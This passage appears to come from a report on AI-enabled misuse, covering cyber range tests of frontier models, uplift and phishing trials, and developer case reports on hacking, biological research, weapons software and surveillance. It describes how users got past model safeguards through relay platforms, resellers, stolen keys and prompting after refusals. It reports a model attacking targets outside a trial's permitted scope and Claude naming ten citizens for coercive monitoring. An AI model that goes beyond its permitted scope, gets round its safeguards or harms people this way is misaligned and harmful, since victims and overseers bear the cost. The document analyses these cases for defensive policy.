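Zero Energy was also small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Most organisations now rely on cloud services, so the test provides little evidence about that part of their defences. Neglected systems would probably have made an attacker's job easier. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The result could also understate the danger in other ways. According to Zorz, the institute thinks the models could perform better with better supporting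 software, a larger budget or a human guide.

The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, so the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but a full intrusion needs many answers, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

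### People with and without a model

The range results do not measure uplift, because nobody compared people's attacks on Zero Energy with and without a model's help. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a different network in *Beyond Automation*. They paired 40 people mainly by experience in penetration testing, the legal work of attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use a model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network, and the model also attacked it once by itself.

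| Result | 20 people with the model | 20 people without | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 66 on average | 27 on average | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Attacked targets outside the permitted scope | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

This is a large effect for a small trial. The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. More than four times as many people with the model as without it reached the internal network, where an intruder could do the most damage. But the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without a model.

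In the biology studies, models working alone often did as well as the people using them. In this trial, the model alone found more weaknesses than the average participant with a model, but it never got past the outer part of the network. Yu and colleagues conclude that combining people with models made deeper attacks possible. Stronger models may not need people for this, since both Astra models took over Zero Energy without help.

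The assisted group made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with eight by the other group, though four people made most of them. This is a serious drawback for legitimate testers, because attacking a system without permission can be a crime, but not for criminals, who have no permitted scope to respect.

The choice of model affects what the trial can show about developers' restrictions. Participants used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because it would carry out authorised attacks without frequent refusals. The trial therefore shows how much help someone could get without an account at OpenAI or Anthropic, but not how much more a frontier model would add. Results on the Zero Energy network suggest that the newest models can be decisive, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed there and its successors succeeded. How long such an advantage lasts depends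 on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, they lagged by six to ten months in 2025, and the institute has since measured narrower gaps. It warns that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by frontier models.

### Phishing

Trials from 2024 found that models could already write phishing messages about as well as people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for fully automated emails from a model, and 56% for emails that a model wrote with human help.

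The model's emails look four and a half times as effective as generic emails, but no more effective than the experts'. The groups were small, with about 25 people each if they were equal, so the test could have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points between the model and the experts. The model clearly saves labor, because it can write thousands of tailored messages while an expert has to spend time on each one. This is probably the main benefit to a criminal, but click rates per message don't measure it.

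Other trials from that year had similar results. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside a large educational organisation, and the human and model versions did about equally well overall. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) compared text messages that GPT-4 and people wrote for the same 25 targets. Participants said they would be likely to click 28.0% of the model's messages and 21.3% of the human ones. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points in favour of the human messages to 16.3 points in favour of the model's, so the two could well be equal.

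Later studies looked at more vulnerable people and more personal messages. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 model-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. The volunteers had agreed to a study of emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more cautious than usual. The trial shows that model-written phishing can work on older people, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether model-written ones work better.

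*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media posts to personalise emails and compared them with real phishing messages. Participants rated the personalised emails 4.17 for realism on average, against 3.77 for the real ones, and emails that seemed more personal also seemed less suspicious. But the researchers had asked participants to judge the emails. A busy person going through an inbox might be easier to fool, or might never open the message.

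None of these trials used a model from late 2026. Better writing may not raise click rates much further, because the 2024 models already matched people. A model's ability to keep a conversation going after the first reply may be the more important change.

### A week of conversation

Some scams depend on weeks of friendly messages before anyone mentions money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could do this part of a scam. The researchers told participants they would get to know two people over WhatsApp in seven days. Only one was a person, who had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which sent short messages, made small typing errors and paused before replying. Both followed a plan based on real scam playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

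On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, about ten (46%) did so when the model asked and about four (18%) when the human asked. Participants also trusted the model significantly more, and one called it "a very good listener". They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The study suggests that a model from early 2025 could pass as a friend for a week and get some people to do what it asked, but it does not prove that models make better scammers than humans. The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university recruits without a professional scammer's months of practice, so the baseline was low. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, though Gressel and colleagues say their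 reasons were unrelated to the study. Newer models could probably pose as a friend for longer, if their safeguards allowed it.

### How close each test comes to harm

In a hacking test, the model's output is the attack itself. The commands that took over Zero Energy would also work on a real network with the same weaknesses. In biology, someone still has to carry out the model's advice by hand, so a high score on a virology test is much weaker evidence of real danger than a successful attack on a cyber range.

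Hacking tests are also much quicker to run. The institute published its results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, whereas the results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out the year after the trial ended. A range can be reset and attacked again, so 12 attempts are easy to arrange, while a biology trial would need a new group of novices each time.

Tests on a cyber range end at the break-in, but a criminal would still have to find something worth stealing and turn it into money without getting caught. Deception trials usually stop even earlier, because researchers cannot take participants' savings. A click may not lead to a loss if the victim then notices a strange web address or the bank blocks the payment. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the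 transaction.

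## Records of cyberattacks run through commercial models

To learn how attackers use Claude, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after the initial break-in.

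### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts during the year, but chose these 832 because it had enough detail about what their users had done. Staff summarised the activity on each account and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave 13,873 observations, covering every stage of an attack in the catalogue.

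Users mostly sought help preparing attacks. Besides malware, they most often wanted help avoiding detection, which came up in 84.4% of accounts. About 80% of the users worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can run commands as well as write them. People who used only the API, only the chat app or only coding tools had similar levels of risk, so the choice of product is a poor guide to how dangerous an account is.

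Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. An account can therefore score fairly high even if Anthropic never identified a victim. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

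The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half contained about 416 accounts, random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points.

Users' requests changed much less than the risk scores did. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves. Requests for help finding valid accounts inside a breached system rose by 8.9%, while requests related to phishing fell by 8.6% and those for building attack tools by 12%. Guru and colleagues call this shift subtle. A modest change in typical scores can still move many accounts across a cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both halves, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would raise the share of accounts above the cut-off from 33% to 56%.

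The study also suggests that the number of techniques someone uses has become a poor guide to skill. Claude helped the least skilled users with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. Anthropic concludes that models now do technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but the study has no record of what the same people could do without Claude.

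### Why the accounts give no rate of misuse

The 6.5% figure describes a selected group of people Anthropic had already caught. Estimating how common such misuse is would require knowing how many customers Anthropic has and how many are attackers, including those it missed. The study gives neither number, nor the total number of accounts banned for hacking.

The selection probably biases the sample in two opposite directions. An account that Anthropic closed after a few requests would leave little to analyse, so the sample may contain too many people who made a lot of progress. It may also miss experts who were never caught because their requests looked like ordinary security work. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger.

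Some of the rise in risk may also be due to selection, because Anthropic may have become better at finding serious attackers. Suppose that 600 low-risk and 300 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of a year. In the first half, the developer catches 30% of each group, or 180 low-risk and 90 higher-risk attackers, so 33% of those caught are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 180 low-risk attackers but catches 228 higher-risk ones, so the higher-risk share rises to 56% even though the attackers' behaviour has not changed.

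For better detection to explain the whole rise in this example, detection of higher-risk attackers would have to improve by a factor of about 2.5 while detection of the rest stayed the same. That seems unlikely in six months, but better detection could explain a good part of the rise. Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. They also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live operations. Anthropic has since used the results to extend its detectors to the riskiest behaviour, which will make future samples hard to compare with this one.

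### From writing malware to running the attack

One account in the study received the maximum score of 100. It belonged to a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic had reported on in November 2025. The group manipulated Claude Code into attacking targets around the world and succeeded against government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries. Claude ran commands, exploited weaknesses, stole login details and made tactical decisions, while people intervened at only a few key moments.

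This group stood out for the software it had built around the model, which let Claude carry the results of one step into the next without waiting for a person. It looked unremarkable by the usual measures. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

In its later report on misuse, Anthropic says this way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigates. In most of the hacking operations it describes from December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. This finding is compatible with the low figure for lateral movement in the study of 832 accounts, because that study covers a broader group and mostly an earlier period. Together, the two sources suggest that automated attacks became common among the most serious cases Anthropic knows of, but not that they are typical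 of misuse.

One of those cases involves a Russian-linked espionage group. Anthropic says its evidence fits public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. It took email from at least eight organisations. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

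The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents also checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, altered the malware until it went undetected. People mainly stepped in to adjust the instructions. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's software, because the attacker has to write something new. Anthropic argues that a group with this kind of automation could, at least in theory, change its malware faster than defenders can respond.

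The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victim paid. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline, and broke into companies that supply software to other businesses. One of the breaches at these suppliers exposed data from roughly 200 customers, and another exposed data from thousands.

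These attacks were fast. In one, the operators went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Often the operators gave the AI a general goal and may not have understood the victim's systems themselves.

One affiliate used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation. In a separate campaign, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A count of accounts opened by attackers would miss both operations.

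These case reports are useful because the developer can see the instructions an attacker gave, which a victim normally can't. But Anthropic withholds most victims' names, so outsiders can't check its account with them. Some details are the criminals' own claims, such as that they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes. The reports also describe only the part of an operation that ran on Claude. The hacktivist, for example, had AI agents check findings from several models.

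The reports don't measure uplift either, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. Anthropic says that a year earlier the same campaigns would have needed many skilled operators, but this is an informed judgement rather than a measured comparison. The best support for it is the randomised trial by Yu and colleagues, in which people with a model got much further into a practice network than people without one.

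### The official record of autumn 2026

Government agencies see attacks from the victim's side, whichever model the attacker used. Their reports changed markedly during the autumn.

On 22 September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At the start of November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

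Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents run an attack. Companies normally use this software to test their own defences. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, says some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers access they could use later. The agency's earlier statements were more cautious, perhaps because it needed time to collect and analyse incidents from September and October. It did not publish a count, so the size of the rise is unknown.

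Japan does publish counts. Companies there have to report leaks of personal data, and the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends in unauthorised access, gives these preliminary figures:

| Month in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
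| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. The 1,264 reports in the six months to September already exceeded the 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The leaks since April affected about 260 million people in total, more than twice Japan's population, so the figure counts many people more than once.

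The rise is too large to dismiss, but it does not mean that attacks became five times as frequent. The Personal Information Protection Commission notes that when a company has outsourced its data, both the company and its contractor may report the same event. One attack on a widely used service can therefore produce many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on a single customer-data service that affected about 2,200 companies. If only half of them had reported it, that attack would have added more to the total than all the incidents in the first half of October.

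The same article covers a private survey that found 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses. Until the summer, these providers had fewer than ten breaches a month. This suggests that the jump reflects a real increase in attacks on shared suppliers, not only double reporting.

The Japanese regulator's figures contain no information about AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, says that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered with the help of artificial intelligence tools", but gives no number or evidence. The timing matches the British reports, which makes it more likely that AI played a role, but the Japanese data alone could not establish this.

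US agencies have warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks without giving figures. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, says that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" means AI, a usage that an executive order requires, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI named no victims or culprits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

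Three governments describe a rise at about the same time, but they probably share intelligence, so their accounts are not fully independent. The Japanese count, however, comes from reports that companies are legally required to make, not from an intelligence assessment. There is good evidence that attacks increased in the autumn and that AI agents carried out some of them, but it does not support any particular estimate of how many.

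### Old weaknesses at lower cost

Many officials say the attacks are faster and cheaper but not new. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the AI agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. It added that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) similarly discussed Anthropic's hacking cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

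This largely holds for the British incidents, but not for some of Anthropic's cases. One group in Hunan, China, included two undergraduates and used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. A related effort found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The hacktivist also used an undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites.

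With AI, students and a lone activist could carry out these attacks. Skilled people found unknown flaws long before AI, so the attacks themselves are not new in kind.

Even when an attack is not new, lowering its cost affects who is worth attacking. Suppose a break-in takes a specialist 40 hours at $100 an hour and succeeds one time in five. Each success costs $20,000 on average, so a criminal would ignore any target that might yield less. If AI agents can make the same attempt for $200, the average cost of a success falls to $1,000, and many small companies that were already vulnerable become worthwhile targets.

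A security team that reviews its alerts each morning can stop an intruder who needs a week to take control, but not one who needs three hours. The FBI now recommends that organisations block stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, then have staff review the decision. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks are likely to grow faster than automated defences.

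According to the British account, the attack software is noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. The Russian-linked group had already automated part of the work of making it so. An organisation that fixes known weaknesses and watches its alerts is probably well protected against the common attacks of autumn 2026, but less so against a state group that targets it specifically.

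### Which models the attackers used

Banning an account can stop only attacks that depend on it, and much of the autumn's activity may not have depended on one. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) examines campaigns that used a free program, released in July 2026, for running AI agents on whichever model the user connects. Vehent, who writes about cloud security, says the attackers chose mid-range open-weight models and relied on well-known methods.

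Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike recovered session records from the attackers' own servers, which are unusually direct evidence that AI agents took part. Later in October, Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used the same program to attack a software supplier.

The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to free software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attacks through resellers reach commercial models, at least when the reseller supplies the model it advertises. Anthropic found one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to another model, and stole their login details. An investigator who relies on a criminal's records may therefore name the wrong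 model.

The dates don't settle the question. The free program appeared about two months before the rise that the NCSC describes, which fits Vehent's explanation. But in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is far better at attacking networks than its predecessor. Anthropic's published cases end in August, so they cannot show whether its customers took part in the autumn attacks.

The malicious hacking cases that Anthropic reported all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which have weaker safeguards or less ability than its Fable and Mythos models. Safeguards may have kept attackers away from the strongest models, or attackers may have found that they didn't need those models. The second explanation is credible because participants in the trial by Yu and colleagues gained so much from a DeepSeek model. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of the stronger models.

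No official source gives the share of attacks that used a commercial API. Estimating it would require investigators to record the model used in each incident they examine, and developers to check their logs for the same attacks, including traffic from resellers and stolen keys. Victims often cannot identify the model, because the commands that reach their network look much the same whichever model wrote them. So far, the record shows that attackers have used commercial models for serious intrusions, and that at least some of the autumn's campaigns were carried out without them.

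## Case reports of biological, weapons and surveillance work

In September 2026 Anthropic described five research projects in which scientists had used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The same report covers six cases of work on conventional weapons, along with surveillance and propaganda operations on several continents. Anthropic says it knows of no company that had published such evidence about biology before. The people in these cases were working on real projects, unlike the volunteers in the laboratory trials, but as with the banned hacking accounts, there is no comparison group.

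### Five projects in biology

Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It describes them as working scientists and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm". In every case, people got around the controls that block access to Claude in certain regions.

| Project | Apparent user | Claude's help | Response of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | Editing research documents, after the first request failed | Blocked the grant application |
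| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution | Study design, data analysis and editing | Allowed the work on weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses evade immunity | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Allowed it |
| A catalogue of venom molecules | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Building the catalogue and software to optimise the molecules | Largely allowed it |
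| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Computational design and progress reports | Largely allowed it |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026 with a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project was gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about the application, and the company investigated further because of the link to a military institute.

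The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Many were virologists, and they came from civilian and military institutions. The platform hid its users' locations and relied on a service that kept no record of what they wrote. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered.

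Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya project continued, and Claude helped edit its documents. Anthropic infers from these documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

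The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The plan was at a very early stage, but it concerned a type of virus that could cause a pandemic if it spread easily between people. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which have lighter safeguards and cannot do expert-level biology. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help, and that the classifiers on its stronger models kept the work on weaker ones. That is plausible, but the case study describes no blocked attempt on a stronger model, and the researcher might have chosen the weaker ones because they were cheaper.

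Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis, experiments and statistical plan. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The application proposed to weaken a virus, so the classifiers did not block it. But knowing how a virus disables immune defences is equally useful for preserving or strengthening that ability. The applicant shared a reseller's account with other customers.

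The classifier is designed to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it mostly did not intervene in the venom and toxin cases, where researchers were working on new molecules. The venom project aimed to find painkillers and antidepressants, but its catalogue also included molecules that could paralyse. The toxin researcher asked Claude to describe some agents vaguely in quarterly progress reports. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, which is much easier to establish than a dangerous purpose.

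### The 30-day search

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many had that potential or how many accounts it had searched, so the findings don't show how common risky research is among Claude's users.

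Some news coverage made the findings sound worse than Anthropic did. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all of the roughly 35 efforts as involving "potentially concerning activity". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons", but Anthropic does not claim that any of them did.

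### The dispute about intent

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens all occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health there, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement doesn't prove a link to weapons either, since the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

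Anthropic treats the efforts to evade its controls as a warning sign. Koblentz accepts that the users could have wanted secrecy, but says they could equally be scientists who want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

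This objection is strong because a cancer researcher in a region where Anthropic offers no service has to evade the same block as a weapons scientist. Evading it therefore does not show which kind of work someone is doing. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain by the block, although a cancer researcher might also want to protect unpublished results.

Two outside experts who reviewed the report before its release were more alarmed than Anthropic, which says its cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease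 Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the critics directly. The closest it came was an interview with Volz, in which its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but that "a military institution doing gain-of-function research is concerning".

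Anthropic's report also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. This example shows that a scientist's sincerity does not prove a programme is harmless. But the example is not evidence against any particular scientist, because someone on an innocent project would be just as sincere.

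The critics have the stronger argument about intent. There is still reason for caution whatever the intent, because an altered virus can escape in a laboratory accident and other people can misuse findings intended for a vaccine.

### The argument for trusted access

The last three biological cases show how little information the content of a request gives a classifier. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access, with checks on institutions as well as users.

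Others also recommend restricting access. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to models with these abilities. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends identity checks for powerful dual-use biological models. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a researcher proposes reserving the biological datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists.

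Broad filters also make models less useful for ordinary users. Park reports that Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, cutting the number of harmless questions it diverted to a weaker model by roughly 85%. Many of these harmless questions were everyday ones, such as what a lab result meant. Trusted access is most useful for scientific requests that even a better classifier cannot sort as harmless or dangerous.

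Checking identities would not have resolved the five cases, though, because the users were real scientists and at least some had credible institutions behind them. Someone would still have had to decide whether each project was acceptable and whether to trust the institution. Weber would deny access to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because he says those countries are developing prohibited biological weapons. This rule would also exclude their cancer researchers and vaccine developers, who would then have a reason to use resellers.

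A trusted-access scheme at one company also does not cover requests sent to another company's model, as the chikungunya platform's were. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes the safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases, but objects that no US policy requires developers to test their models for biological risks to national security. Trusted access would be much more effective if every developer of a comparable model had to adopt it, but it still would not cover open-weight models.

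### Software for rockets and drones

Anthropic found three cases of weapons work in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Claude to develop military software. They already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware, so Claude mainly replaced programmers and sped up the paperwork.

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz says the context makes clear that it was the Iran-backed Houthi militia. Claude wrote and tested software to steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. The group used separate copies of Claude for coding, research and code review. It hid the purpose of the work, and the safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all.

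The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the users were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service. Its ban ended their access to Claude's programming help, but they had already built simulation tools that work offline. They presumably also kept the code, so the ban may have slowed the programme without undoing what Claude had contributed.

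A small freelance team in Russia used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The design allowed an onboard model to choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Claude had saved its work in the team's files, so a ban could not remove it. The team had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so most of its activity would have looked harmless.

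One of the Chinese users built software for planning attacks on air defences. It had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user had also connected the software to a model on a private network, so at least some of its functions could probably keep working without Claude.

Some military work is even harder to recognise. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, write price enquiries and prepare tender documents, likely for Russian government and defence customers. Each request looked like routine office work, but the combination exposed the operation, together with briefings in which the manager described the aim as avoiding European trade controls. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, but these seem unlikely to catch an ordinary-looking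 request for a quotation.

### Surveillance in Mali and China

The clearest example of a ban that came too late is from Mali, where a single subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a national surveillance platform. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards.

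Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around this. One component produces an intelligence dossier on any phone number without asking the user for a warrant. The consequences could be serious, because the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

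Claude designed and wrote the software, but other models, running on the platform's own servers in Mali, analyse the intercepted messages. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's engineering help, but the platform kept running.

In China, Claude helped with the routine work of monitoring dissidents. Anthropic linked one group of accounts to city-level police and state security bodies. Claude refused one user's request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic does not say what happened to the ten people. A local security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

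The ban closed the accounts, but the reports and the list of names could not be taken back. The bureau had also written a manual on using AI for this work, which included a prompt for making Claude act as an intelligence analyst. Staff could presumably follow much of the manual with another model.

According to The Next Web, Klein said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not changing whom governments target. In one Chinese operation, a religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts shrank to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In another, a user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur armed groups. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Lower costs matter even if the targets stay the same, because the expense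 of analysts and translators used to limit how many people an agency could watch.

The safeguards worked best when users stated their purpose. Claude refused two Iranian surveillance units when they openly asked for profiling or propaganda, but it helped with many of their requests to build surveillance tools. Such requests can look like normal programming when taken one at a time.

### Influence operations

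Anthropic describes nine influence operations, in which people tried to manipulate public debate while hiding who was behind it. In one, a French advertising company used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them through about 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters. The articles' political positions appeared to depend on who was paying.

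Few real people seem to have taken much notice of the thousands of articles that the network wrote with Claude. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. But the sites were already publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations that it disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least two and a half months to find readers.

The ban stopped the company from writing more articles with those Claude accounts. It did not affect the websites or the X accounts, so Anthropic published identifying details to help other companies act against them.

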